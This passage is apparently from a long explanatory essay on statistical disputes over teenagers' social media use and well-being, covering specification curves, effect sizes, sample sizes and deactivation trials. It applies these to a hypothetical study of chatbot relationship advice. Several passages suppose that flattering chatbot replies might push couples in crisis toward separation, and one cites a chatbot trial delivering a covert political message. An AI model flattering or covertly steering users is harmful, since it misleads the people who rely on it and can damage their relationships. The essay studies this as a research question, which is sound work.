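The study covered 355,358 adolescents. About three-quarters of them came from Monitoring the Future, another American survey, which allowed 40,966 specifications. The Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born around 2000, asked teenagers 24 relevant questions and their parents 25. With six measures of technology and a choice about controls, the number of possible analyses exploded:

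(2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁵ − 1) × 6 × 2 = 603,979,752

Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004 analyses. They used every question on its own, the scales from earlier research, and a random selection of other combinations of questions.

The median slope between technology use and well-being was −0.035 in the Youth Risk survey, −0.005 in Monitoring the Future and −0.032 in the British data. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. A comparison that became famous found this link about as negative as the one between eating potatoes and well-being.

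In 2017, Twenge and colleagues used Monitoring the Future to argue that new media were harming teenagers. Orben found that their analysis choices for social media fell at the 12th percentile of the curve, meaning that nearly nine in ten alternatives gave a less negative result. Their choices for reading news online fell at the 55th. An unusual choice can still be the best one, but readers of the 2017 paper could not tell how much the answer depended on it.

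Orben and Przybylski's own medians depended on choices too, as these results from their study show.

| Choice | Survey | Median slope with one option | Median slope with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which technology | Youth Risk | Television: −0.012 | Electronic devices: −0.071 |
| Which technology | Monitoring the Future | All measures: −0.005 | Social media: −0.031 |
| Which technology | British | All measures: −0.032 | Social media: −0.056 |
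| Who rates well-being | British | Parents: about 0 | Teenagers: −0.046 |
| Whether to adjust | British | With controls: −0.005 | Without controls: −0.068 |

Much of the later disagreement was about what the median combined. It also covered parents' ratings and television, so it was of little use to someone who wanted to know how social media relates to teenagers' own reports of unhappiness.

### The choices that moved the answer

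Twenge, Haidt and colleagues objected in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), published in the same journal as the study. Summarising their case in *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* (After Babel, 2023), Haidt wrote that Orben and Przybylski had made six analytical choices, "each one defensible", that together hid a larger association.

One reason was the choice of exposure. Twenge complains in *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small* that the study counted watching television, talking on the phone and owning a computer as screen time. The table supports her, since the link with social media was about six times the overall median in Monitoring the Future and nearly twice the median in the British survey. Even so, a link of −0.056 is far from the figures that Twenge and Haidt report.

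Separating girls from boys explains more of the gap. In the 2020 comment, the correlation between social media use and depression among girls was about 0.17, according to The Coddling, the website for Haidt and Greg Lukianoff's book. In 2022, Haidt and Twenge re-ran the specification curves with Kevin Cummins and Jimmy Lozano. Using Orben and Przybylski's choices, they found associations equivalent to correlations below 0.05. When they looked only at girls and social media, left out controls that might lie on the causal path, and weighted each well-being scale equally, the median slopes ranged from −0.11 to −0.24.

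Combining categories can make a link look weaker. Suppose that social media use and well-being have a correlation of −0.20 among girls and zero among boys, and that four other activities, such as gaming and television, have no link with well-being or with social media use. A researcher who averages all five activities will find a correlation of −0.20 ÷ √5, or about −0.09, among the girls. Adding an equal number of boys reduces it to about −0.045, and averaging that with the result for a second outcome that has no link reduces it to about −0.02. Each step is reasonable for some purpose, but the final figure is about nine-tenths smaller than the correlation between social media use and well-being among girls.

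*Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* calls this "blending" and argues that it helps explain why analysts of the same data still disagree. Critics have made the same charge against three of Przybylski's later papers, on internet use around the world. *Where Science Meets Discourse* (Przybylski and Vuorre, 2025) rejects it, saying that those papers estimated separate associations for each country, analysed different technologies separately, and never set out to study teenage girls on social media. This defence is fair, but it is also a good reason not to cite the papers as evidence about those girls.

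Splitting the data has its own risk, because a researcher who examines enough subgroups will find a large link in one of them by luck. Twenge had been analysing two of the three surveys for years before 2022, so her group already knew some of the data when it chose its restrictions. Orben and Przybylski could not have shown that they planned their analysis before looking at the data, and Orben says nobody using public datasets can prove this. Other studies, including some that Twenge and Haidt had no part in, had also found stronger links among girls, which supports the split by sex.

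The choice of outcomes also mattered. Of the 20,004 British specifications, 10,008 used parents' ratings and 9,996 used teenagers' answers, so the median gave the two about equal weight. If Orben and Przybylski had run all 604 million, two-thirds would have used parents' ratings, because parents answered 25 questions and teenagers 24, and each extra question doubles the number of combinations. A median over specifications therefore gives most weight to the topics with the most questions, which aren't necessarily the most important. The 2022 re-analysis weighted scales equally to try to fix this.

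### Controls that may be part of the effect

The hardest disagreement was about controls. In the British data, adjusting for background factors cut the median slope from −0.068 to −0.005. Orben took this as a sign of how much good controls matter. Twenge and Haidt objected that some of the controls, such as how happy a teenager was at school, were closely tied to depression and might be part of how social media harms teenagers.

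Closeness to parents, another of the British controls, shows the problem. Suppose that one SD more social media use goes with 0.2 SD less closeness, and that each SD of closeness raises well-being by 0.4 SD. Social media also lowers well-being directly, by 0.04 SD. If phones are what drive parents and daughters apart, then:

total effect = direct effect + effect through closeness = −0.04 + (−0.2 × 0.4) = −0.12

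If social media harms girls partly by making them less close to their parents, an analysis that adjusts for closeness will report −0.04 and miss two-thirds of the harm. If instead girls who were already less close to their parents went online for company, −0.04 is the right answer, not −0.08. The survey data would look identical in both cases. Running the analysis both ways shows how much the result depends on adjusting for closeness, but choosing between the two results requires information about what happened first. Closeness could also be both a cause and a result of social media use, in which case neither result is right.

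Missing answers also complicate the comparison. Orben and Przybylski dropped anyone who had skipped a question that a given analysis needed. The typical British analysis included 11,018 people without controls and 6,566 with them. Some of the fall from −0.068 to −0.005 could therefore come from losing families who left questions blank, and Orben warns that such losses may bias the estimates. Running the analysis without controls on the same 6,566 people would show how much of the fall came from the controls and how much from the lost families.

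### How far apart the two sides are now

Orben and Przybylski answered the 2020 comment in the same journal with new analyses of two of the surveys. They had already begun to study social media separately from other screen use. *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) followed teenagers over time and described the effects as "small at best", different for girls and boys, and dependent on the method of analysis. Orben told The Markup that her early work had looked at screen time in general, and that the change in life satisfaction was probably too small for a person to notice.

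Orben's 2020 review found a correlation of −0.10 to −0.15 between social media use and well-being. Because this covered boys and girls together, After Babel treats it as compatible with a figure of 0.15 to 0.20 for girls alone, and calls the agreement a surprising convergence. The two sides seem much closer on the size of the correlation than their reputations suggest, but they remain far apart on whether it reflects an effect of social media. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) argues that the harm is large enough to show up across whole populations, which none of the specifications above can test.

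### The statistical case against the median

Christoph Semken and David Rossell are statisticians who belong to neither camp. In *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022), they accept that a specification curve is a good way to display results, but they object to taking the curve's median and testing whether it differs from zero.

One simulation generated data on 1,000 people in which an exposure had no effect on the outcome, but a background factor was related to both. Of the two specifications, the one that adjusted for the background factor gave the correct slope of about 0, and the one that ignored it gave about 1. Their median was about 0.5, which has no useful interpretation. The test found a significant effect in all 100 such datasets. A larger sample would not have helped, because half of the analyses would still have omitted the background factor.

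The same thing would happen in a study of couples. If half of the specifications ignored how troubled each couple had been before seeking advice, the median would include much of the false difference from confounding by need. Simonsohn and colleagues could reply that they include only valid specifications, which excludes any that omit a known confounder. That answer works when researchers know which variables are confounders, but Orben and Przybylski ran every analysis with and without controls because the field did not agree on them.

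Semken and Rossell also showed that averaging opposite results can make it look as if there is no link. In the British survey, they compared the heaviest social media users, at seven or more hours a day, with teenagers who used none. According to the teenagers, the heavy users' odds of depressive symptoms (the chance of having them divided by the chance of not having them) were 2.72 times as high as the non-users' (95% interval 1.92 to 3.85). According to parents, the heavy users had about half the odds of serious difficulties overall (0.49, interval 0.38 to 0.62).

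These figures look far more alarming than a slope of −0.056, partly because they compare the two ends of the range instead of people one SD apart. Semken and Rossell cannot explain why parents and teenagers disagree so sharply. The two groups answered different questions, and parents may mistake a quiet child with a phone for a contented one. The researchers found that the link between social media and depression was stronger among girls, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when they divided teenagers into those with and without a problem, which discards information.

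In place of the median, they recommend a weighted average that gives more influence to analyses the data support:

weight of one analysis = e^(−score ÷ 2) ÷ the sum of e^(−score ÷ 2) over all analyses

The score falls when an analysis fits the data better and rises with each variable it adds. An analysis whose score is 10 points lower than another's gets about 148 times the weight in the average. In the made-up data, the analysis that included the background factor fitted far better, so it got most of the weight and the false effect disappeared. Semken and Rossell average only over choices about controls and subgroups, and by default they report a separate result for each pair of technology and outcome.

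This is a clear improvement on the median, but it does not settle the argument about closeness to parents. Closeness helps predict well-being whether it is a cause or a result of social media use, so a method that rewards good prediction will tend to include it either way. If closeness is a result of social media use, including it removes part of the effect. Semken and Rossell say that their method cannot replace theory in choosing variables, and that their results are associations.

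### A grid for chatbot advice

Researchers could easily analyze a survey of couples about AI conflict advice in hundreds of ways. Suppose they question both partners before either has asked a chatbot about the relationship, and again some months later. Choosing among four measures of exposure, five outcomes, six sets of controls and three groups gives them 4 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 360 possible analyses.

| Choice | Options | Can the results share one average? |
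|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Hours of chatbot use; whether the person asked about a dispute; number of disputes asked about; share of replies that took the user's side | No, these are different experiences |
| Outcome | User's satisfaction; partner's satisfaction; conflict frequency; repair attempts; separation within a year | No, one can improve while another gets worse |
| Controls | A: none. B: age, sex and income. C: B plus both partners' earlier satisfaction. D: C plus earlier conflict as the user reports it. E: D plus earlier conflict as the partner reports it. F: E plus how often the couple talk now | Only C, D and E, and E is the best of them |
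| Group | Couples who were calm, strained or in crisis at the first survey | No, the advice may help some and harm others |

The exposures, outcomes and groups define 60 separate questions, and the six sets of controls give six answers to each. Flattering replies might make couples in crisis more likely to separate but have no effect on other couples. Hours of chatbot use, mostly spent on work and recipes, might be unrelated to any of the outcomes. A median over all 360 answers would then hide the effect of flattery among the null results for hours of use, much as including television hid the result for social media.

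Researchers also need to be careful about how they combine outcomes. Averaging the two partners' satisfaction can hide a loss to one of them, and separation should not be averaged with satisfaction because some couples are better off apart.

Three of the control sets do not belong in the main results. Sets A and B do not adjust for the trouble that leads people to ask for advice, so they are useful only for showing how much that adjustment changes the results. Set F adjusts for how often the couple talk now, which the advice may have changed. If a woman takes her complaints to a chatbot and stops raising them with her partner, set F will hide that part of the harm. It tests only whether advice affects satisfaction in ways other than changing how much the couple talk. Removing A, B and F leaves 180 analyses, three for each question.

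Within each question, many smaller decisions are interchangeable. Researchers could use the four-question satisfaction index or a longer version, record income in bands or exact amounts, and keep or drop couples who missed one survey. A specification curve works best for these choices, because no theory favours one option and any disagreement among the results is a warning.

*Beyond Screen Time*, a study of adolescents' smartphone use, comes close to this layout. It combined 20 kinds of phone use, three mental health outcomes and nine choices of controls into 540 specifications, then reported the results separately for each kind of use, with 27 analyses for each. The median slope was 0.01 for taking online courses, 0.09 for playing games and 0.14 for watching television. A single figure for "smartphone use" would have hidden these differences.

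Testing 60 questions still risks false alarms. If chatbot advice had no effect on anything, about three of the 60 would show a statistically significant result by chance at the usual threshold. Researchers should therefore name one or two main comparisons in advance, such as the link between asking about a dispute and each partner's satisfaction six months later, and label the rest exploratory. They can do this more easily than Orben or Twenge could, because they can publish their plan before anyone has collected the data.

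### What more analyses cannot repair

Every estimate in a specification curve contains errors of two kinds as well as chance:

estimate = true effect + error shared by every analysis + error particular to this analysis + chance

Comparing specifications can expose errors particular to some of them, but not errors they all share, because shared errors push the whole curve in the same direction. In the previous section's fictional population, harmless advice appeared to raise the separation rate by 6.9 percentage points. If the survey had no questions about earlier trouble, any number of specifications would show roughly that difference, and their agreement would look reassuring even though they all had the same error.

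Testing the curve against data with no association would not catch this error either, because advice and separation really are associated in that population. Orben and Przybylski's curves passed the same test in all three surveys, but Orben cautions that the links may be spurious. Shared errors can also hide harm. For example, poor guesses about chatbot use could weaken every slope in the grid.

*Social media and youth mental health* (2024), which Douglas Parry co-wrote, uses simulations and specification curves to show that models that leave out confounding factors can lead to biased conclusions. It urges researchers to write down what they think causes what before they choose their variables. For chatbot advice, that would mean stating whether earlier conflict leads people to seek it, whether seeking it changes how much a couple talk, and which of these the survey measured early enough.

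The curve can still give a hint that confounding remains. As the fictional couples showed, a better question about earlier trouble removes more of the false difference. So if the estimate keeps falling as that measure improves, for instance from set C to set E, it would probably fall further with an even better measure. If the estimate barely changes, that is mildly encouraging, although it would also barely change if the confounding came from something none of the questions touched, such as one partner's secret affair.

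## How large must an effect be to matter, and to be detected?

The best-known claim in the teen social media debate is that technology is about as bad for teenagers' well-being as eating potatoes. Orben explains in *Improving Transparency* that in a survey of hundreds of thousands of teenagers, even a tiny link is statistically significant, so significance doesn't show whether the link is large enough to matter. She and Przybylski therefore ran the same analysis on other things the surveys had asked about, including sleep, bullying, wearing glasses and eating potatoes.

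In the Youth Risk survey, one standard deviation (SD) more technology use was associated with 0.049 SD less well-being, and one SD more potato consumption with 0.042 SD less. The figure for being bullied was 0.212, more than four times as large as for technology. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being (−0.061) than using technology did (−0.042). Orben used these comparisons to argue that the effects were probably too small to justify a policy change.

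### What the potatoes can show

Few readers have any feel for 0.049 SD, but they know that potatoes are harmless, so the comparison spread quickly and lost some of its meaning. Scientific American's *The Kids (Who Use Tech) Seem to Be All Right* described technology's effect as a shift of under half a percent in teenagers' emotional health. That figure was the share of the variation in well-being that technology use could account for, not a change in how anyone felt. The article then gave 2.7 and 4.3 as the figures for marijuana and bullying without explaining that these were multiples of technology's slope. A reader who took them for percentages would think bullying mattered eleven times as much as technology, rather than four times.

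A different comparison would have left a very different impression. In the British survey, the slope was −0.042 for technology, −0.043 for binge drinking and −0.041 for having been arrested, so a journalist could have written just as accurately that screens are as bad for teenagers as getting arrested.

Arrest has such a weak link partly because it is rare. For a yes-or-no exposure, the correlation is:

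r = gap between the two groups in SD × √(share exposed × share not exposed)

If 2% of teenagers have been arrested and they are 0.3 SD less happy than the rest, the correlation is 0.3 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.042. A considerable harm to a few people can therefore produce the same correlation as a slight harm to nearly everyone.

The link between eating potatoes and sadness in teenagers presumably comes from something else, such as family income. It shows how easily correlations of this size arise when neither thing causes the other. Psychologists call such correlations "crud". *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (Primbs, Pennington and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that in some fields they reach 0.10. Crud is the best argument for the potato comparison. It gives us reason to doubt that the survey reveals technology's effect at all,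 but it isn't evidence that the effect is tiny, as most readers concluded.

Critics also objected that the technology figure averaged social media with television and gaming, which diluted it, as re-analyses of the same surveys showed. Random measurement error also shrinks the link for technology but hardly affects the one for glasses, because teenagers are bad at estimating their hours online but know whether they wear glasses.

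A correlation also assumes a straight-line relationship. *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020) made this point about Orben and Przybylski's diary study. Light users of digital media often do better than both heavy users and people who use none, and a straight line through such a pattern can be nearly flat. In the Irish survey, 12.0% of heavy weekday users had adjustment problems, compared with 6.4% of light users. A correlation near zero would have hidden this difference, though the difference doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems.

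Haidt's side makes similar comparisons. Using the same British survey, Haidt and Rausch report that girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. They set this beside the figures for too little sleep (2.45), online harassment (2.56) and poverty (1.22). These comparisons make the link look alarming, just as the comparison with potatoes made it look silly, mostly because of how readers feel about the benchmarks. None of the numbers is an estimate of a causal effect.

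### Why variation explained is a poor guide

Orben and Przybylski's figure of at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being is a squared correlation, so the correlation itself is:

r = √0.004 ≈ 0.06

In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the study, the researchers said that knowing how long a teenager spends on devices would not help them much in predicting her well-being. They are right about prediction, but squaring the correlation makes the link look smaller than it is. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, explain why with a game in which a player tosses a 5-cent coin and a 10-cent coin and keeps those that land heads. The coins' correlations with the payoff are 0.45 and 0.89, so the 10-cent coin correctly counts for twice as much. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which makes the 10-cent coin seem to matter four times as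 much.

They also give a rough rule for turning a correlation into numbers of people. If researchers divide teenagers into heavier and lighter users, and into a happier and an unhappier half, then the share of heavier users in the unhappier half is about:

50% + (r × 100%) ÷ 3

With a correlation of 0.06, about 52% of the heavier users and 48% of the lighter ones would be in the unhappier half. If technology were the cause, four in every hundred heavier users would be in that half because of it. Some people would call that negligible and others would not, but both would find it harder to judge the effect from "0.4% of the variance".

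The percentage of variation explained is most misleading when the outcome is rare. Funder and Ozer cite an aspirin trial in which the correlation between taking the drug and avoiding a heart attack was only 0.03, yet this meant 85 fewer heart attacks among 10,845 people. Primbs and colleagues object to using this example to defend small effects in general. They cite the psychologist Christopher Ferguson's analogy that bulletproof vests have a tiny correlation with survival across a whole population, because hardly anyone gets shot, but a large effect on people who are shot. They argue that psychologists seldom study groups in which most people could not benefit, so a small correlation in psychology usually does mean a small effect.

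That reply is fair for a loneliness scale, on which anyone's score can move. Separation is more like a heart attack, since few couples separate in a given year. If AI conflict advice raised the yearly risk from 2% to 2.4%, one in six separations among users would be due to the advice. Yet in a study with equal numbers of users and non-users, the correlation between using the advice and separating would be only 0.014. Advice would explain about 0.02% of the variation in separation, about a twentieth of the share that made the effect of screens look trivial.

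### Do small effects add up?

People who argue that small effects matter often cite baseball. In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that a professional player's skill explains about 0.3% of the variation in whether he gets a hit on a single turn at bat. That is a correlation of 0.056, slightly below the figure for teenagers and technology. But a player bats about 550 times in a season, and over that many turns the same skill helps separate the best teams from the worst.

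Funder and Ozer apply the idea to marriage. They imagine someone who dislikes her job and comes home tired every evening, which makes her slightly more likely (r = 0.05) to snap at her spouse. They think this hardly matters on any one evening but probably would over two years of work, again about 550 occasions. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022), in *Small Effects*, compare psychology with genetics, where many causes each contribute a little, and argue that small effects are the most likely to be real.

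The analogy applies less well to the surveys of teenagers than it seems to. Abelson's figure is for one turn at bat, but the surveys related a teenager's usual habits to her general well-being, so their results should already include much of any effect that builds up over months. The analogy fits the experiments on conflict advice better, because several of them measured the effect of a single conversation.

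Even there, researchers have to show that the effects build up. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues found 48 articles that cited Götz and colleagues. Of these, 31 did so to argue that some effect was important, and none considered reasons why it might not be. Orben and Przybylski are among the co-authors, so the warning comes partly from one side of the dispute over teenagers and social media, but the count is easy to check. Primbs and colleagues add that researchers on implicit bias have long claimed that its effects accumulate but have not been able to demonstrate it.

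Anvari and colleagues list forces that can cancel an effect as well as forces that can enlarge it. People get used to things, push back, or return to their usual level of happiness. For a couple, the important question is how much they recover between quarrels. If each quarrel that one of them takes to a chatbot costs 0.02 SD of satisfaction and they never recover, then 50 quarrels cost a full SD. If they recover half of the accumulated loss before the next quarrel, the loss levels off at:

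loss per quarrel ÷ share recovered between quarrels = 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 SD

A single-conversation experiment would give the same result for both couples. In the eight-week political trial, hearing the chatbot's covert message more often did not shift opinions further, which is a reason not to assume the worse case. Quarrels could still be different, because one quarrel can end with somebody moving out before the couple has a chance to recover.

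Effects can also differ between groups of people. Anvari and colleagues describe American marriage programmes that drew on research with middle-class couples but served poorer ones. Of eight sites, one had positive effects, six had no effect and one had negative effects. The results of a chatbot trial among paid online volunteers could likewise fail to hold for other users.

### What an average can hide

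If conflict advice lowered everyone's satisfaction by 0.1 SD, scores on the 21-point satisfaction index would fall by about half a point, which no couple would notice. If severe distress is defined as scoring below a cutoff that 5% of people fell below before the change, and scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff is 1.645 SD below the old average but only 1.545 SD below the new one. After the change, 6.1% of people would fall below it. Among a million people, about 11,000 more would be in severe distress.

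Haidt and Rausch use the same arithmetic for social media. In trials where people cut down, well-being rose by about 0.22 SD on average. On a questionnaire with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, they treat scores below 41 as a sign of probable depression. About 7.7% of people would score that low. If everyone gained 0.22 SD, 5.0% would, about a third fewer.

This calculation assumes that everyone's score shifts by the same amount. If people near the cutoff for depression gained nothing and cheerful people gained a little more, the average would still rise by 0.22 SD while the depression rate stayed the same. Researchers can avoid the assumption by counting how many people in each group fall below the cutoff.

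Harm can also be concentrated in a few people. If advice lowers well-being by 3 SD for one person in a thousand, say because she goes back to a violent partner, and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by only 0.003 SD. The share in severe distress rises from 5% to about 5.1%. Both figures change less than they did when everybody lost half a point, even though a thousand people in every million are much worse off.

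Gains may also offset losses and hide them in the average. *How should we investigate variation*, in *Meta-Psychology*, recommends comparing the whole spread of individual effects with the smallest effect worth caring about. If the average effect of advice is zero but individual effects vary around it with an SD of 0.1, 2.3% of users lose more than 0.2 SD and another 2.3% gain more than that. An ordinary trial can't identify these people, because each gets only one version of the chatbot and nobody sees how they would have fared with the other. The article suggests looking for factors that explain the variation or studying individuals closely. For conflict advice, an obvious first factor is how much trouble the couple were in beforehand.

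### How many couples a study would need

Small samples can miss effects that matter. Funder and Ozer point out that a study needs about 1,500 people to distinguish an observed correlation of 0.05 from zero. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.05 takes more people than that, because a study of 1,500 would miss it about half the time.

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, they have four chances in five of getting a statistically significant result. With the usual 5% two-sided test, the number of couples needed in each group to compare two separation rates, p₁ and p₂, is roughly:

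n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and threshold: (1.96 + 0.84)², before rounding. If 2% of couples ordinarily part each year and advice raises this to 2.4% among users, then:

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0234) ÷ 0.004² ≈ 21,000

So researchers would need about 42,000 couples in total. They would expect around 420 separations in one group and 510 in the other, and would have to distinguish those roughly 90 extra separations from chance. For differences in SD units, the formula is simpler: n = 15.7 ÷ d², where d is the difference.

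| What researchers compare | Without advice | With advice | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction | – | 0.2 SD lower | 390 people |
| Average satisfaction | – | 0.1 SD lower | 1,600 people |
| Separations in a year, couples already in crisis | 15% | 18% | 2,400 couples |
| Separations in a year, all couples | 2% | 2.4% | 21,000 couples |
| Separations in a year, when a tenth of couples use the advice | 2.00% | 2.04% | 1.9 million couples |

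Studying only couples in crisis cuts the required sample to about a ninth, because separations are more common among them and the same relative increase therefore produces more extra separations. The result would apply only to such couples, but they are also the most likely to ask a chatbot for advice. If satisfaction scores from before and after the trial correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score roughly halves the number of people needed.

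Rare, severe harms are easier to detect by counting cases than by measuring average well-being. Detecting a fall of 0.003 SD in average well-being would take about 1.7 million people per group. If severe harm normally affects one person in a thousand and chatbot advice doubles that rate, researchers counting severe cases would need about 23,500 people per group. That is still a very large trial, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could run it if it had a way to learn what happened to those users.

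### Why flat divorce figures would prove little

The last row of the table is for a study of a whole society. If only a tenth of couples use the advice, an increase of 0.4 percentage points among them adds 0.04 points to the overall rate. The sample needed grows with the square of this dilution, so an effect ten times smaller needs a sample nearly a hundred times larger. Studies of a new law face the same problem if the law changes few people's behaviour.

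In a country with 60 million couples, an increase in the annual separation rate from 2.00% to 2.04% would mean 24,000 extra separations a year. *The Case Against Social Media*, from After Babel, points out that a product can be extremely dangerous without affecting national statistics if few people use it. Haidt and Rausch think this doesn't apply to social media, because most teenagers use it for hours a day. By Pew's estimate, only 10% of American adults turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice, so national statistics could still miss serious harm from chatbots' advice about conflicts.

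National divorce records cover nearly everyone, but other changes in the divorce rate could still hide a 2% rise. Chance alone would move a count of 670,000 divorces by only about a tenth of a percent, so the rise would stand out if nothing else changed. But the American rate fell from 2.7 divorces per 1,000 people in 2019 to 2.3 in 2020, then rose to 2.5 in 2021 as the courts reopened. A 2% rise from 2.4 would take the rate to about 2.45, which might not change the published figure, since the government rounds to one decimal place.

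A steady divorce rate can also hide an effect. Divorce has been falling in the United States for decades, so if it stopped falling, chatbots could be one of the reasons. Steady divorce figures in 2028 would not show that chatbot advice is harmless, because they would probably look much the same if the advice had broken up tens of thousands of couples. A sudden rise would be equally poor evidence of harm, because so many other things could have caused it.

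### Setting the smallest effect of interest

Both sides in the debate over teenagers and social media already knew the size of the effect when they argued about whether it was too small to matter. Orben herself called for researchers to specify the smallest effect of interest in advance, which makes it much harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as trivial or overstate a welcome one.

Setting a threshold also makes null results more informative. Suppose the threshold is a fall of 0.1 SD in the partner's satisfaction. One trial estimates a fall of 0.03 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.03 to a fall of 0.09. The whole interval is short of the threshold, so any average harm is probably too small to matter. Another trial also estimates a fall of 0.03 SD, but its interval runs from a gain of 0.15 to a fall of 0.21. Neither result is statistically significant, but the second rules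 out very little. The first trial would need about 2,100 people per group, and the second only about 240. The finding that flattery did not make people blame the other person more is encouraging but inconclusive, because that experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 SD.

One way to find a threshold is to ask people what they notice. Couples could fill in the satisfaction index twice, a few months apart, and also say whether their relationship had got better, a little worse or much worse. The average drop among those who answered "a little worse" is roughly the smallest change people can feel. The threshold for a group average should be lower, since an average fall of 0.1 SD could mean one person in ten lost a full SD while the other nine stayed the same.

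A reasonable starting threshold would be 0.1 SD for each partner's satisfaction after six months, judged separately so that a gain for the user can't cancel a loss for the other person. Separations need a different threshold because some are beneficial. Researchers could count only those that leave at least one person less safe or worse off, and treat two extra cases a year per 1,000 couples as enough to matter. If ten couples per 1,000 ordinarily separate this way each year, detecting that increase would take about 43,000 couples per group. Researchers who can't afford a study that large should admit that theirs is too small to test the threshold rather than raise it, because the cost of a study has no bearing on how much harm is acceptable.

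Even one extra case of serious violence per 10,000 couples would matter, but no realistic trial could detect an increase that small. If the ordinary rate were ten per 10,000, a trial would need about 1.6 million couples in each group. Investigators will have to examine such cases one at a time, reading what the chatbot advised and finding out what happened next.

Primbs and colleagues argue that researchers should weigh an effect against the drawbacks of changing it, so the threshold also depends on the decision being made. Training a model to flatter less takes fairly few resources, so a small harm would justify it. Stopping chatbots from discussing relationships at all would take help away from people like Coco, who made peace with her parents with an AI's help, so it should require evidence of a much larger harm.

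AI companies should not choose these thresholds, because a high one would let them report that their product has no meaningful effect. Psychologists should not choose them alone either, because how many break-ups are too many is a question of values, and some researchers have already taken sides. A public health agency could convene a panel that includes people who have asked chatbots about their relationships, partners who were discussed in those conversations, couple counsellors and domestic violence workers. Statisticians would translate each proposed threshold into numbers of people, and companies could give evidence about costs but would have no vote. The partners matter most, because they bear much of the risk and never agreed to it. The panel should publish its thresholds, its reasons and any dissent before anyone sees the data.

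## What do experiments that take the technology away show, and what do they miss?

In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit people who already use a technology, pay a randomly chosen group to stop for several weeks, and compare them with people who carry on. Survey respondents, by contrast, have chosen for themselves how much to use the technology. Economists have run deactivation experiments with Facebook and Instagram, and in 2026 a team led from Stanford ran one with AI assistants.

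The payment affects who takes part. Someone who can't imagine a month without Instagram will turn the offer down, so the results apply only to people willing to stop at that price. Paying only one group to quit can also make the two groups behave differently. The quitters may report feeling better because they think the researchers hope for it, while the others have less reason to keep answering surveys. Newer trials therefore pay the control group to stop too, but only for a day or a week. The comparison then measures only the effect of the extra weeks, so it would miss most of the benefit if that came in the first week and lasted.

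Some people take the offer and then log back in. Researchers can detect this with company records or tracking software, and correct for it:

effect of stopping = difference in outcome between the groups ÷ share of normal use that the payment removed

If paying people to stop using a technology cuts their use by 80% and raises the paid group's well-being by 0.04 standard deviations, the effect of stopping completely is 0.05 standard deviations. The change in use caused by assignment to the paid group is called the first stage. When it is small, even a large effect of stopping is hard to detect.

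Some participants also drop out, which is called attrition. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but dropout can make them differ later. If the people who hated being offline stop answering surveys, quitting will look better for people than it was.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). The analysis covered about 1,600 people. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends, and also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and had less polarised political views. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and many used Facebook less after the trial ended.

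Two of the same economists then helped run a trial about 20 times larger, in partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2026). They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for the first week only. Over the next five weeks, about 90% of the control group used the platform on a typical day, compared with 15% to 20% of the $150 group.

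Participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many other outcomes in the study. On average, the changes were equal to about 4 people in 100 answering "often" instead of "sometimes" when asked how often they felt happy. The Facebook improvement was about 22% as large as the average benefit of psychological treatments such as mindfulness training, and the Instagram improvement was about 15% as large.

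Some groups may have larger effects than the averages show. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, while the gain from leaving Facebook was concentrated among people over 35. Haidt would expect the Instagram result, but Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the study included nobody under 18.

People who left Instagram moved all of the freed time to other phone apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, and people who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of theirs. The trial therefore compared Instagram with whatever people used instead. Someone who loses ChatGPT for a month could likewise ask Gemini or strangers on Reddit, and the result would depend on which she chose.

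The researchers also analysed their data as if they had never run an experiment, by comparing heavier users with lighter ones and by following the same people over time. Both methods gave estimates that differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions, and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is the best argument for running trials, because most of the evidence about teenagers and social media comes from those two methods.

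Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and only about one in 500 ended up in the main analysis. The researchers weighted the results to resemble each platform's regular users in race, education, political party and platform use, but weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured.

### The quarrel over pooling the trials

Many smaller trials have asked people to cut down on social media, and researchers disagree about what the combined results show. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, averaged 27 experiments and found a benefit of 0.088 standard deviations from using social media less, with a confidence interval that just included zero. He concluded that experiments should not be used to support the claim that social media is linked to mental health. That goes too far, because the interval also includes effects about twice the size of his average.

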